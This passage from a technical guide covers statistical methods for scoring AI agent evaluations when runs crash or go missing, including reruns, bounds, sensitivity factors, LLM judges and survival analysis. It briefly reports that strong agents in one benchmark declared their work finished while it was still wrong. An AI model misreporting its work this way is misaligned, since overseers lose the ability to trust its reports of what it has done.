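Item response models are another way to predict missing results. They give each AI model an ability and each test item an easiness and a discrimination, which measures how strongly success on the item depends on ability. In the version that Qu, Heng and colleagues (2026), in *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models*, use, the chance that a model with ability θ answers an item correctly is

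1 / (1 + exp(−(aθ + b) / σ))

where a is the item's discrimination, b its easiness, and σ a scaling constant. A strong model's missing result on an easy item is then probably a pass.

Qu and colleagues simulated the answers of 1,000 models to 1,000 items, removed some of the answers in three ways, and compared their own estimation method with four existing programs. They repeated each simulation 50 times.

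| Class | How they removed answers | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Missing completely at random | At the same rate everywhere, up to 80% | Accuracy fell as more answers went missing; their method matched the best alternatives |
| Missing at random | More often toward the end of the list of models and the list of items | Much the same |
| Missing not at random | All incorrect answers to some randomly chosen items | Their method still ranked models and items well; a widely used program, mirt, never produced an estimate |

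The fourth program, py-irt, did poorly almost throughout.

The second simulation is an easier test than it sounds. The experimenters assigned abilities and item properties at random, so a model's place on the list was unrelated to its ability. The losses were uneven, but they were no more likely to remove right answers than wrong ones, so even the complete-case score would have been correct on average. In a real evaluation, however, long tasks are both harder and more likely to crash.

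The third simulation is a harsher test, but it treats every model alike. The affected items lost every model's wrong answers, and the other items lost nothing. Those complete items probably kept the ranking accurate, but the scores can still be too high. If models would answer half of all items correctly and a fifth of the items lose their wrong answers, the complete-case score would be 0.5/0.9, or about 56%, instead of 50%. The simulation also doesn't cover filters that block one model's answers more often than another's, which could change the ranking as well.

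### Rerunning a random sample of lost runs

Evaluators can often replace part of the assumption with new data. Suppose the evaluator in the running example repeats ten of the 20 missing runs, chosen at random. Three pass, five fail and two are lost again. The success rate in the sample is then between 30%, if both lost runs would have failed, and 50%, if both would have passed. Applying that range to all 20 missing runs gives 6 to 10 passes, so the estimated score is between 60% and 64%.

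In general, if s of N scheduled runs passed, u had no score, and the evaluator reruns m of those u, of which a pass and c are lost again, the estimated range is

(s + u × a/m) / N to (s + u × (a + c)/m) / N

Its width is the share of outcomes that were missing multiplied by the share of reruns that failed to produce a score, here 20% × 20% = 4 percentage points. Because the ten were drawn by lottery, they are a fair sample of the 20 whatever caused the losses, so the evaluator no longer has to assume that the missing runs resemble the scored ones.

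The 60–64% range ignores sampling error, which is large with only ten reruns. Allowing for it at the 95% level widens the range to about 57–68%. This is hardly better than the 57–69% range the evaluator would get by choosing the ten runs by convenience, which would reveal nothing about the other ten and leave 12 outcomes unknown.

Choosing reruns at random helps much more in large evaluations. In the version with 10,000 runs and 2,000 missing outcomes, if the evaluator reruns 100 of the missing runs and the same proportions pass, fail and get lost, a random sample gives a range of about 58–66% after allowing for sampling error. A convenience sample of the same size gives 54–74%, almost the same as no reruns.

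Statisticians call this design double sampling. *Combining Double Sampling and Bounds to Address Nonignorable Missing Outcomes* (2017) proposes it for randomized experiments and combines it with worst-case bounds. In *Double sampling for informatively missing data*, Levis, Mukherjee and colleagues (2022) develop it for studies based on health records, where outcomes may be missing for reasons related to the outcomes themselves. A study of long-term outcomes after weight-loss surgery prompted their work.

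There is an important difference between following up a patient and rerunning an agent. A researcher who reaches a missing patient can learn that patient's actual outcome. A rerun is a new attempt that may go differently from the lost one. The method therefore needs a further condition: on each task, the rerun must have the same chance of success as the lost run. In symbols,

P(rerun passes | task) = P(lost run would have passed | task, run was lost)

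The assumption holds if the reason a run was lost is unrelated to how that attempt was going, as when a server fails before the agent starts. Evaluators can then rerun the affected tasks to correct for missing runs being on harder tasks, even if nobody recorded what made those tasks hard.

The condition fails if good attempts at a task are more likely to crash than bad ones. In the earlier example of retrying, the true success rate was 50%. Of the first 100 runs, 30 passed and 25 crashed, and 20 of the crashed runs would have passed. If the evaluator reruns all 25 with the memory limit still in place, the expected range is 37.5–43.75%. This is much narrower than the worst-case range of 30–55%, but it excludes the true value. If the evaluator removes the limit before the reruns, the expected estimate is 42.5%, which is still too low because new attempts succeed 50% of the time, while 80% of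 the lost ones would have succeeded. An evaluator who suspects this kind of loss should fix the fault, rerun a random sample of all the scheduled runs, including those that already have scores, and base the estimate on only the new results.

Even when losing the original runs did not bias the results, the reruns may happen under different conditions. *Async-RBench* (2026), a benchmark of agents working asynchronously, has a good rule for reruns. After a documented infrastructure fault, its evaluators repeat the run with the same task, model and configuration, and never choose the best of several valid attempts.

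Some changes are outside the evaluator's control. Roongta and colleagues warn that a model with the same name may behave differently later. Tasks can also change: in their audit of Terminal-Bench 2.0, Buchanan and colleagues found that 43% of the 28 tasks needing repair had broken because outside software, public interfaces or web content had changed. They detect many such changes by running the task's known-correct solution again, and evaluators can do the same before a rerun. To check whether the model has changed too, evaluators can include some tasks that already have scores. If the system passed 60% of those the first time and passes 80% now, the reruns are probably not a fair substitute for the lost runs.

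## Assumptions between the worst case and missing at random

Sometimes an evaluator can't rerun the lost runs or justify assuming that they were as likely to succeed as scored runs of the same length. In the invented evaluation, that assumption reduces the worst-case range of 54–74% to a single estimate of 62.3%. Several weaker assumptions give a range narrower than the worst case, and the logs may support one of them even when they can't support the stronger one.

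### Assuming a direction

Trials of ways to stop smoking commonly count everyone who drops out as still smoking. As Higgins, White and Wood (2008), in *Imputation methods for missing outcome data in meta-analysis of clinical trials*, point out, few people believe what this implies, which is that everyone who quit stayed in the trial to report it. A milder assumption is that dropouts quit no more often than the people who stayed. The equivalent for an evaluation is that lost runs were no likelier to succeed than scored runs in the same stratum:

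P(Y = 1 | R = 0, X = x) ≤ P(Y = 1 | R = 1, X = x) for every x

The lower end of the range stays at 54%, because the lost runs could all have failed. The upper end assumes that the lost runs succeeded at the same rates as the scored runs, which adds 1.8 short, 4.5 medium and 2.0 long passes. The range is therefore 54–62.3%. If the evaluator instead assumes that lost runs were no less likely to succeed than scored runs, the range is 62.3–74%.

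The "no likelier" assumption is defensible when the logs show that most agents were stuck before their runs crashed, for example because they kept repeating a command that used up the memory. The "no less likely" assumption is reasonable when a safety filter mainly stops correct answers. An evaluator may have such evidence for only some tasks. If the evaluator applies the "no likelier" assumption only to the long tasks, the range is 54–66%.

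If the assumption is in the wrong direction, the resulting range excludes the true success rate. In the earlier example of retrying, the first 100 runs had 30 passes and 25 crashes, and the true success rate was 50%. An evaluator who assumed that crashed runs were no more likely to succeed than completed runs would report 30–40%. Correctly assuming that they were at least as likely to succeed gives 40–55%.

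In *Partial identification for discrete data with nonignorable missing outcomes*, Daly-Grafstein and Gustafson (2023) simulated studies of 1,000 people with 40% of outcomes missing to test how a wrong assumption about the missing data affects the results. Their analysis assumed that the outcome was more common among the people whose data were missing. Their 90% intervals contained the true treatment effect 94% of the time when this assumption held, but only 59% of the time when the reverse was true. The intervals were about equally wide in both cases (0.34 and 0.35 on average), so a reader could not tell from the width that the assumption was wrong.

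In more than half of the simulations with the wrong direction, the data did clash with the assumptions so badly that the method gave no interval. This was possible because the analysis also used an instrumental variable, which here means something that affects whether an outcome goes missing but not the outcome itself. Evaluators can create one by assigning runs at random to two servers that differ only in how often they lose runs:

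| Server | Share of runs lost | Success rate of scored runs | Range for all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 60% | 54–64% |
| B | 40% | 70% | 42–82% |

With enough runs, random assignment makes the true success rate nearly the same on both servers, so it must lie where their ranges overlap, between 54% and 64%. For server B's rate to fall in that range, its lost runs must have succeeded 30–55% of the time, compared with 70% for its scored runs. The evaluator therefore has evidence that B's lost runs were less likely to succeed than its scored runs and doesn't need to assume it. The argument fails if the servers differ in other ways, such as speed, that affect whether finished runs succeed.

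### Treating causes differently

Outcomes can be missing for reasons that depend on the result or for unrelated reasons. *Bounding causal effects with an unknown mixture of informative and non-informative missingness* (2024) narrows the worst-case range by placing an upper limit on the share of missing outcomes that are of the first kind.

Suppose 12 of the 20 lost runs in the invented evaluation failed before the agent's first action (2 short, 5 medium and 5 long), and the other 8 crashed partway through. If the evaluator assumes that the 12 early failures resemble scored runs of the same length, they add 5.6 expected passes. The other 8 could add anywhere from 0 to 8 passes, so the overall pass rate is between 59.6% and 67.6%. If the evaluator also assumes that those 8 were no more likely to pass than scored runs of the same length, the range narrows to 59.6–62.3%.

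This depends on the early losses not being concentrated on tasks that are hard for their length.

### Limiting the size of the difference

An evaluator who has no evidence about whether lost runs would have done better or worse than scored ones may still doubt that the difference was large. Mavridis and White (2019), in *Dealing with missing outcome data in meta‐analysis*, recommend checking how results change under reasonable departures from the missing-at-random assumption.

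One way to set the size of a departure is through the odds of success, the number of successes divided by the number of failures. Let p be the success rate of scored runs in a stratum, q the rate that its lost runs would have had, and λ the factor between their odds:

q / (1 − q) = λ × p / (1 − p), so q = λp / (1 − p + λp)

Higgins and colleagues call λ the informative missingness odds ratio. When λ is 1, outcomes are missing at random. When it is 0, all lost runs would have failed, and as it approaches infinity, all would have passed. Using odds keeps the resulting success rate between 0% and 100%, whereas doubling the 89% success rate on short tasks would give 179%.

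Suppose the evaluator allows λ to be anywhere from ½ to 2, separately in each stratum:

| Task length | Lost runs | Scored passes to failures | Success rate with odds halved | Success rate with odds doubled | Expected passes among lost runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 2 | 34 to 4 | 81% | 94% | 1.6–1.9 |
| Medium | 8 | 18 to 14 | 39% | 72% | 3.1–5.8 |
| Long | 10 | 2 to 8 | 11% | 33% | 1.1–3.3 |
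| All | 20 | 54 to 26 | | | 5.9–11.0 |

Adding the 54 known passes gives a range of 59.9–65.0%. This range treats the success rates of the scored runs as exact, although only ten of those runs were on long tasks. To include the uncertainty in those rates, the evaluator can use multiple imputation as before, but draw each success rate, multiply its odds by λ, and then simulate the missing results.

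### Is a factor of two enough?

The factor λ is easier to judge in terms of crashes. By Bayes' rule, it also equals the odds that a run that would succeed goes missing, divided by the odds that a run that would fail does. On the long tasks, a factor of 2 means that about 62% of the runs that would succeed went missing, compared with 45% of those that would fail. In the retrying example, the crash rates were 40% and 10%, so the odds differed by a factor of 6. Allowing only a factor of 2 there would have given a range of 36–44%, which excludes the true rate of 50%.

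An unrecorded feature can also produce a large factor. In the earlier example, all eight missing medium runs were on high-memory tasks, and the scored high-memory runs had 4 passes and 8 failures. If the missing runs had the same odds of passing, λ for the medium tasks was 0.39, which is outside the assumed limits. A factor of two is therefore not always cautious enough. An evaluator who knows about such a feature should adjust for it before choosing a factor for any remaining difference between missing and scored runs.

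The best evidence for a factor comes from earlier lost runs whose results the evaluator later recovered, for example by resuming saved sessions after an outage. If those runs came from the same kinds of tasks as the missing runs and stopped for the same reasons, the evaluator can compare their odds of success directly with those of scored runs.

Without such evidence, evaluators can at least use the recorded reasons for missing data. Higgins and colleagues did this for 17 trials of haloperidol, a drug for schizophrenia. They counted patients who left because the treatment was not working as not improved, and assumed that patients who lost touch improved at the same rate as others in their group. Under these assumptions, patients on the drug were an estimated 1.79 times as likely to improve as those on placebo, up from 1.57 times when the researchers ignored the missing patients. Applying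 a factor of 2 to both groups instead gave a ratio of 1.42, and a factor of ½ gave 1.70. Only the worst case, with a ratio of 0.94, removed the apparent benefit.

Evaluators should choose the factor before seeing how wide a range it gives. According to Manski, choosing assumptions to reach a predetermined conclusion is one of the practices that make research seem more certain than it is.

### Comparing two systems

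These assumptions can settle comparisons that the worst-case bounds leave undecided. The rival in the earlier example had 59 known passes and 20 missing outcomes. Suppose it passed 35 of 38 scored short runs, 21 of 32 medium ones and 3 of 10 long ones.

| Assumption about the lost runs of both systems | Rival's lead |
|---|---|
| None | −15 to 25 points |
| No likelier to succeed than scored runs | −3.3 to 15.1 |
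| Odds within a factor of two, separately for each system | 1.4 to 12.0 |
| Odds differ by the same factor, up to two, for both systems | 6.5 to 6.9 |
| Missing at random | 6.8 |

Knowing the direction of the difference between lost and scored runs isn't enough to rank the systems, because one system's lost runs could have been much worse than its scored runs while the other's were the same. If that difference is at most a factor of two, the rival is ahead on this schedule. If the factor is the same for both systems, it hardly affects the lead.

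The same pattern appears in *Ovulation triggers in unassisted reproduction, an old question still unanswered*, a meta-analysis of fertility treatments. The odds ratio for pregnancy was 1.22 when both groups had a factor of 2 and 1.26 when both had a factor of ½. When one group had a factor of 2 and the other had ½, it was 1.04 or 1.47, depending on which group had which factor.

Assuming a common factor is reasonable if both systems ran on the same servers and lost runs to faults that neither system caused. The assumption is hard to defend if one system's runs hit memory limits and the other's triggered a safety filter.

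### The tipping point

An evaluator can calculate how different the lost runs would have to be to change a conclusion, instead of choosing a factor. For the invented system to score 70%, 16 of its 20 lost runs would have to pass, compared with the 8.3 expected if outcomes are missing at random. Even if every lost short and medium run passed, 6 of the 10 lost long runs would also have to pass, although only 2 of the 10 scored long runs did. If the lost runs passed at the same rates as the scored runs, the chance of 16 or more passes would be about 1 in 9,000.

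| Largest factor between the odds | Range |
|---|---|
| 1 (missing at random) | 62.3% |
| 2 | 59.9–65.0% |
| 3 | 58.6–66.6% |
| 5 | 57.4–68.4% |
| 10 | 56.1–70.5% |
| No limit | 54–74% |

If the same factor applies to every stratum, the expected score reaches 70% when λ is about 8.2. On long tasks, the fault would then have removed 77% of the runs that would have succeeded but only 29% of those that would have failed. The factor of 6 in the retrying example would give an expected score of 69%. The evaluator can't rule out a score of 70%, but anyone who believes the score is that high has to explain why the fault mostly removed runs that would have succeeded.

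The claim that the system would score at least 60% has much weaker support. It holds if at least 6 of the lost runs would have passed, which is fewer than expected. But the expected score falls below 60% once λ drops to about 0.52, which would take only a modest tendency for failing runs to crash. The two thresholds are on either side of the 62.3% estimate, so reporting that estimate alone would hide how much better the evidence supports one conclusion than the other.

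*Learning From Imperfect Research Designs* (Cooper, Duarte and colleagues, 2026) applies the same approach to causal claims in political science, gradually relaxing an assumption until a published conclusion fails. One study had used a get-out-the-vote campaign to argue that voting is habit-forming. The argument relied on the assumption that the campaign affected turnout in later elections only by getting people to vote in the first one. When Cooper and colleagues allowed even a slight direct effect on later turnout, the data no longer supported the claim.

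### Using an imperfect measurement

A lost run may leave behind a transcript or other record that bears on how it would have ended. Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong (2026), in *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data*, show how to use such evidence even when it is a poor predictor. Their method needs a measurement F for every run, lost or scored, that satisfies

F ⟂ R | Y, X

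A weak shadow variable is a measurement that, among runs with the same recorded features and the same true result, has the same distribution whether or not the run went missing. The measurement can be noisy or biased, as long as its errors follow the same pattern in missing and scored runs.

Suppose a model reads part of each medium-length transcript and marks some runs as promising. It marks 12 of the 18 runs that passed, 2 of the 14 that failed and 3 of the 8 that went missing. If q is the share of lost runs that would have passed, then

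3/8 = q × 12/18 + (1 − q) × 2/14

and q is 44%, or about 3.5 passes. An evaluator who instead treated the mark as another recorded feature, like task length, would estimate 4.2 passes. That calculation assumes that, among runs with the same mark, successes and failures were equally likely to go missing. The shadow method doesn't need this assumption, but it is very sensitive to chance in a stratum this small. If the model had marked one more lost run, the estimate would have been 5.5 passes.

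When the only results are pass and fail, any mark that is more common among passes than failures (or less common) gives a single answer. With partial credit, a yes-or-no mark usually leaves a range. Finding it takes two linear programs, which search for the lowest and highest values of a sum that satisfy a set of linear equations. Let α(f, y) be the share of all runs with a known score y and measurement f, β(f) the share that are lost and have measurement f, and w(y) the unknown number of lost runs for every scored run with true score y. Within each stratum, the programs minimize and maximize

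Σ_y Σ_f y × α(f, y) × (1 + w(y))

subject to

Σ_y α(f, y) × w(y) = β(f) for every f, and w(y) ≥ 0

The equations rule out any set of results that would not reproduce the marks on the lost runs. For example, suppose 100 runs can each score 0, 0.5 or 1, and 20 of them go missing:

| Score | Runs | Marked as promising |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 6 |
| 1 | 30 | 24 |
| Missing | 20 | 8 |

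The marks narrow the possible range of the average score from 40–60% to 46.7–52%. At the low end, about 13.3 of the lost runs would have scored 0 and 6.7 would have scored 1. At the high end, 16 would have scored 0.5 and 4 would have scored 1. Both mixtures would produce eight marks on average.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on 3,300 customer-service conversations from the Chinese retailer JD.com. Human annotators had rated every conversation from 1 to 5, so the true average was known. The researchers simulated missing ratings by prompting language models to play randomly chosen customers and estimate how likely they were to leave a rating. They then had models assess the conversations and used the assessments as shadow variables. On average, this narrowed the range for the mean rating from 2.05 points to 0.23, even though the assessments were only loosely related to the ratings (the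 average rank correlation was between 0.29 and 0.39, depending on the prompt).

The simulated gaps were favorable to the method because the researchers assigned customers at random, so a customer's general willingness to leave ratings was unrelated to how the conversation went. Even so, a statistical test rejected the required condition in about a quarter of the prompt-model combinations, although the departures were small. For such cases, the researchers provide a version of the linear programs that allows limited violations and gives a wider range.

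### Could a model read a partial transcript?

The models in the customer-service experiment read whole conversations. A crashed run's transcript stops early and may end with an error message, which could make a model judge it more harshly than a scored run, even if both would have had the same result. To avoid this, the evaluator should hide the error message and cut scored transcripts at the step where the crashed run stopped, using only scored runs that were still going at that point.

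Whether the condition then holds depends on why the runs were lost. If outages occurred at random times, interrupted runs should look like uninterrupted ones at the same step. The condition is harder to justify for memory crashes, because the transcript may show the agent loading large files. A model might rate that as progress or as carelessness. Either way, its assessments of lost runs would differ from its assessments of scored runs, even among runs that would have ended the same way. A run that failed before the agent started has no transcript to assess.

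Differences in difficulty can also break the condition. If the lost runs were on harder tasks and the model gives runs on hard tasks low scores, it will score lost runs low even when they would have succeeded. Comparing runs of the same task solves this, but then the model has to tell good attempts from bad ones, which is harder than recognizing a hard task. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) examines how much of a failure monitor's accuracy remains when runs are compared this way. One system it describes, FailFast–RestartSmart, includes pairs of successful and failed runs of the same task in its training data to control for difficulty.

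The early steps of a run may be weak evidence of its outcome. *PrefixGuard* (2026) gives an example of runs with the same first steps and different outcomes. *Last Step Matters* (2026) found that measures of an agent's uncertainty were of limited use for predicting failure midway through long runs, and that successes and failures separated clearly only near the end. Predictors do better when they can abstain. In *Divergent Paths* (2026), a predictor that stopped runs only when it was confident predicted the outcomes of 45% of runs early on one benchmark, with 84% accuracy, and 37% on another, with 90% accuracy.

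A predictor of this kind could label each run as a likely pass, a likely fail or unclear. If it labels most lost runs unclear, the result will be imprecise but not necessarily biased. The approach is most promising for random outages late in a run, when the evaluator has several scored runs of the same task. For runs lost to memory crashes or safety filters, the evaluator would first need to recover some of them and check that the predictor labeled them as it did scored runs with the same result.

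### Why more judges may not help

An evaluator might ask several models to judge whether each lost run would have passed, and trust them when they agree. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) proves that without assumptions about how the judges' errors are related, any pattern of votes, even a unanimous one, is consistent with any true success rate from 0% to 100%. The judges might make the same errors if, for example, they all favor transcripts in which the agent sounds confident, whether or not its work is correct.

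Shared errors are common in practice. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine model judges provided about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on the same 51 items (5.1%), whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones, even when unanimous. Choosing judges from different model families or varying their prompts did not eliminate the shared errors.

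What helps is outside evidence of how accurate the judges are. If a judge recognizes at least a share a of the runs that would pass and at least a share b of those that would fail, and says that a share v of the lost runs would have passed, their true success rate q satisfies

(v + b − 1) / b ≤ q ≤ v / a

with q also limited to between 0 and 1. Suppose the judge says that 8 of the 20 lost runs in the invented evaluation would have passed, and validation shows that it recognizes at least 80% of passes and 90% of failures. The true rate is then between 33% and 50%, so the overall score is between 60.7% and 64%. With 70% accuracy on both, the range is 56.9–65.4%.

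These accuracy figures must hold for the lost runs. Testing the judge on complete transcripts isn't enough, because it may do much worse on partial ones. Evaluators who use several judges should validate each one and keep its votes separate. When Chen, Rambachan and Tamer used three models to label toxic text, keeping the votes separate made the range about half as wide as using only the number of votes.

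## Runs stopped before they finish

If an outage stops a run after four hours, the evaluator doesn't know how it would have ended, but does know that the agent had not succeeded by then. Dropping the run discards this information. Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies the time until an event, uses it, with the agent's success as the event. Statisticians developed the methods for medical studies and tests of machine parts, where the event is usually a death or a breakdown.

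### Planned limits and unplanned stops

A time limit that is the same for every run causes no difficulty if the estimand is success within that limit, because a run that reaches the limit without succeeding is a failure. For example, *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) gives each agent 20 steps and records the step at which it makes a claim that ends the episode, if it ever does. The share of agents that have made such a claim by any given step can then be found by counting.

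Outages and crashes stop runs at different points before the time limit, so nobody knows what the agents would have done in the remaining time. *Nonparametric Estimation from Incomplete Observations* (Kaplan and Meier, 1958) calls such interruptions accidental losses and distinguishes them from controlled losses, which result from a decision to stop observing.

Controlled losses also need careful handling when the planned time limits differ. In one of Kaplan and Meier's examples, investigators test 100 items for two years and another 1,000 for only one year. In the first year, 820 of the 1,100 fail, so 25.5% survive. Of the 30 items tested for a second year, 15 survive it. The estimated two-year survival rate is therefore 25.5% × 50% = 12.7%. Dropping the 250 items that were still working when their one-year test ended would give 15 out of 850, or 1.8%. If the same numbers described agents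 completing tasks instead of items breaking down, dropping the unfinished runs would raise the estimated success rate from 87% to 98%, because every early success would still count. The 12.7% estimate requires the two groups to be alike, which an evaluator can ensure by assigning time limits at random.

A run that ends early is censored only if it could still have succeeded. *PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) measures how long robots take to move objects between bins. It treats an attempt as censored if time runs out while the robot is still working, but sets the time to success to infinity if the robot loses an object outside its workspace or triggers a safety stop. An agent that submits a wrong answer after two hours has also failed for good, and treating its run as censored would wrongly assume that it could have succeeded later.

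### Ten runs with an eight-hour limit

Suppose an agent attempts the same task ten times, with a limit of eight hours:

- Four runs succeed, after 1, 2, 3 and 5 hours.
- Outages stop three runs, after 2.5, 4 and 4 hours.
- Three runs reach the limit without succeeding.

If none of the three interrupted runs would have succeeded within eight hours, the success rate is 4 out of 10. If all of them would have, it is 7 out of 10. The range is therefore 40–70%. A. V. Peterson published the general form of these bounds in 1976, and Lindqvist (2006), in *Competing Risks*, writes them as

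F_s(t) ≤ G(t) ≤ F(t)

G(t) is the chance that a run would succeed by time t if nothing interrupted it. At every hour, it lies between F_s(t), the share of runs seen to succeed by then, and F(t), the share that had either succeeded or stopped early. By hour 3, for example, three of the ten runs had succeeded and an outage had stopped one, so G(3) is between 30% and 40%.

The Kaplan–Meier method reduces the range to a single estimate. At each success, the evaluator counts the runs still going just beforehand and calculates the share of them that did not succeed at that moment. Multiplying these shares together gives the estimated chance of still not having succeeded:

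S(t) = Π (1 − d_j / n_j), over all success times t_j up to t

where d_j is the number of successes at time t_j and n_j the number of runs still going just before it.

| Hour | What happened | Runs still going just before | Share that did not succeed | Estimated chance of no success yet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One success | 10 | 9/10 | 90.0% |
| 2 | One success | 9 | 8/9 | 80.0% |
| 2.5 | Outage stops one run | 8 | | 80.0% |
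| 3 | One success | 7 | 6/7 | 68.6% |
| 4 | Outages stop two runs | 6 | | 68.6% |
| 5 | One success | 4 | 3/4 | 51.4% |
| 8 | Three runs reach the limit | 3 | | 51.4% |

The estimated success rate within eight hours is 100% − 51.4% = 48.6%.

This is the same as giving each interrupted run the success rate of the runs that continued past the point where it stopped. Four runs continued past hour 4 and one of them succeeded, so each run that stopped at hour 4 counts as 0.25 of a success. The run that stopped at 2.5 hours had more time left and counts as 0.36. Adding the four known successes gives 4.86 out of 10. The complete-case score is higher, at 4 out of 7 (57.1%), because it is equivalent to giving the interrupted runs the success rate of all the completed runs, even though the interrupted runs had already missed the chance of an early success.

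Ten runs give only a rough estimate. Kaplan and Meier's variance formula gives a standard error of about 19 percentage points, roughly what seven complete runs would give. The method also can't estimate success beyond the time limit. With unlimited time, the three runs that reached the limit might all have succeeded, or none might have, so the estimate could be anywhere from 48.6% to 100%.

### The independent-censoring assumption

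The 48.6% figure depends on the assumption that, among runs that have not yet succeeded, those that stop would have gone on to succeed at the same rate as those that continue. This assumption holds when the time at which a run would succeed is independent of the time at which something would stop it. Statisticians call the assumption independent censoring, a version of missing at random in which the recorded feature is how long the run had gone without succeeding.

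The times in the table can't show whether it is true. The evaluator would have the same record if the agent had been about to finish in all three interrupted runs, for a true rate of 70%, or if it had been stuck in all three, for a rate of 40%.

More runs would not show whether the times of different kinds of ending are independent. Tsiatis (1975) proved in *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks* that, however often each kind of ending occurs at each time, a model with independent times reproduces those frequencies exactly. A good fit is therefore no evidence of independence. In one of Tsiatis's examples, 37% of individuals would survive to age 10 if only the first of two causes of death existed, but the usual calculation, which assumes independence, gives 14% even with perfect data.

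Kaplan and Meier had already noted that data on when each run ended, and whether it finished or was interrupted, cannot by themselves show that the time to finish and the time to interruption are dependent. They suggested splitting the sample by another variable into groups where the two times are closer to independent. For agents, one such variable is the task. If some tasks take longer and also run on less reliable servers, pooling them with the other tasks can bias the estimate even when the outages are unrelated to how each attempt was going.

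Slud and Rubinstein (1983), in *Dependent Competing Risks and Summary Survival Curves*, calculated how large this bias can be. They divided a population into five equal groups, with event rates in the ratio 1:2:3:4:5, and censored about two-thirds of the observations. When the event would have happened to 60% of the population, the pooled Kaplan–Meier estimate was 52% if the groups with the fastest events also had the most censoring, and 68% if they had the least. Averaging separate curves for each group, weighted by the group's share of the population, removes this error. The error was small in most of their other examples and became serious only when censoring was heavy and strongly related to the event rate.

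### When progress affects how long a run lasts

Longer runs are more likely to hit an outage, but that doesn't violate the assumption. In the earlier example of provider outages, successful attempts took 300 calls and failed ones took 100, so the success rate among scored runs was about 45% instead of the true 50%. An evaluator can recover the 50% by treating success and giving up as competing risks, meaning two ways for a run to end. At call 100, half of the runs still going give up. The rest all succeed if nothing interrupts them, so the estimated success rate is 50% × 100% = 50%.

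Run length varies widely between agents. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked agents to work on 222 tasks for set periods. When the requested period was 16 times as long, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra worked about 12 times as long, but Anthropic's Fable 5.1 worked only 1.9 times as long. If both agents took an hour at the shorter request and outages stopped 5% of active runs every hour, outages would stop 46% of Astra's runs and 9% of Fable's at the longer request. The Kaplan–Meier method can correct for these stopped runs as long as the outages don't depend on how well the agent is doing.

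The assumption fails when the chance of stopping at a given hour depends on how close the agent is to success. A capable agent may reach a final test that runs out of memory, while a weaker one never writes anything worth testing. The capable agent may also spend its budget sooner because it has found a promising approach and started expensive experiments. In both cases, the stopped runs were closer to success than those that continued, so the estimate is too low. If the harness instead stops agents that keep repeating themselves, or an evaluator cancels runs that look hopeless, the estimate is too high.

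Medical researchers face the same ambiguity. *Relaxing the independent censoring assumption in the Cox proportional hazards model* notes that patients may leave a trial because their health is getting worse or because they have recovered. Lindqvist gives an example from engineering. A maintenance crew services a machine because it shows signs of breaking down, so the crew's decision depends on when the machine would have failed.

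*Permutation Tests Based on the Copula‐Graphic Estimator* warns that dependent censoring is a particular problem when comparing two groups that lose different shares of their members. If a weak agent's runs mostly stop when it is stuck and a strong agent's mostly stop during the final test, the method overrates the weak agent and underrates the strong one, so it understates the gap between them.

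Capability also affects which planned limit a run reaches. *EngiWorld* (Gao, Qu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents engineering tasks with a five-hour limit and a turn limit of 100 to 300, depending on the task. Most of the weaker models' failures came from running out of turns, while the two strongest models mainly failed by declaring that they had finished when their work was still wrong. However, the highest-scoring model, Claude Opus 5, was one of only two whose runs reached the five-hour limit. A shorter time limit could therefore have reduced the best model's successes more than those of some weaker models.

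### Between the estimate and the bounds

Slud and Rubinstein also offer a compromise between assuming independence and assuming nothing. They let the interrupted runs succeed at ρ times the rate of runs that continued. This is similar to the odds factor λ for missing outcomes, but it applies at every moment after a run stops. In the ten-run example:

| ρ | Estimated success within eight hours |
|---|---|
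| 0 (no interrupted run would have succeeded) | 40% |
| ½ | 44.9% |
| 1 (independent censoring) | 48.6% |
| 2 | 53.5% |
| No limit | 70% |

An evaluator who can justify a factor of two in either direction would report a range of 44.9–53.5%. If the runs stopped because of memory crashes during final tests, a factor of two could be far too small.

Slud and Rubinstein tried the method on 167 men in a prostate cancer study who had died of heart attacks, strokes or blood clots in the lungs. They estimated what share would have gone 51 months without a fatal heart attack if the other causes had not killed them first. Peterson's bounds gave 17–43%, and a factor of two narrowed this to 26–36%.

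### Partial credit and checkpoints

When an outage interrupts a run, a correct solution may already be on the disk. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko examined 158 of Astra's runs and found that in 14 the agent had gone to sleep after apparently finishing, and in 74 it was re-checking earlier work. If the evaluator grades the files from the three interrupted runs and one that stopped at hour 4 passes, the range narrows to 50–70% and the Kaplan–Meier estimate rises to 57.1%.

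Files that don't pass may still show how far the agent had got. Suppose the task has a checkpoint, such as a program that compiles, and two of the four runs that continued past hour 4 had reached it by then. One of those two later succeeded, and neither of the two that hadn't reached it did. If both runs that stopped at hour 4 had also reached the checkpoint, each counts as half a success, and the overall estimate is 54.3%. If neither had, each counts as zero, and the estimate is 42.9%. With this adjustment, the evaluator has to assume independent censoring only among runs that had made the same progress. The estimates are very uncertain with so few runs, but in a large evaluation the adjustment could remove much of the bias.

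The checkpoint has to predict success at the actual task. Gao and colleagues tested four engineering goals in two versions. In one version, agents had to use particular programs in a set order and were checked on the intermediate files, and all 28 runs failed. In the other, only the final design was checked, and 13 of 28 runs succeeded. So missing intermediate files would have been poor evidence that an agent could not produce the design.

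The partial credit a run has earned when it is stopped is a lower bound on its final score only if the agent can't lose that credit. If the scoring rule keeps credit once earned, a run stopped after meeting six of ten equally weighted requirements would have scored between 0.6 and 1. If the rule grades only the final files, the agent could still have broken something that worked, so the score could have been anywhere from 0 to 1.

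Under some scoring rules, a run earns almost no credit until the end. In the design optimization tasks in *EngiWorld*, a design that breaks any engineering constraint gets zero. Of 231 runs, 169 scored zero, 53 got partial credit and 9 got full marks. A zero for an interrupted run on such a task is weak evidence of how close the agent was to a valid design, so evaluators should record which constraints the design already met.

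### Terminal-Bench with up to 32 times as long

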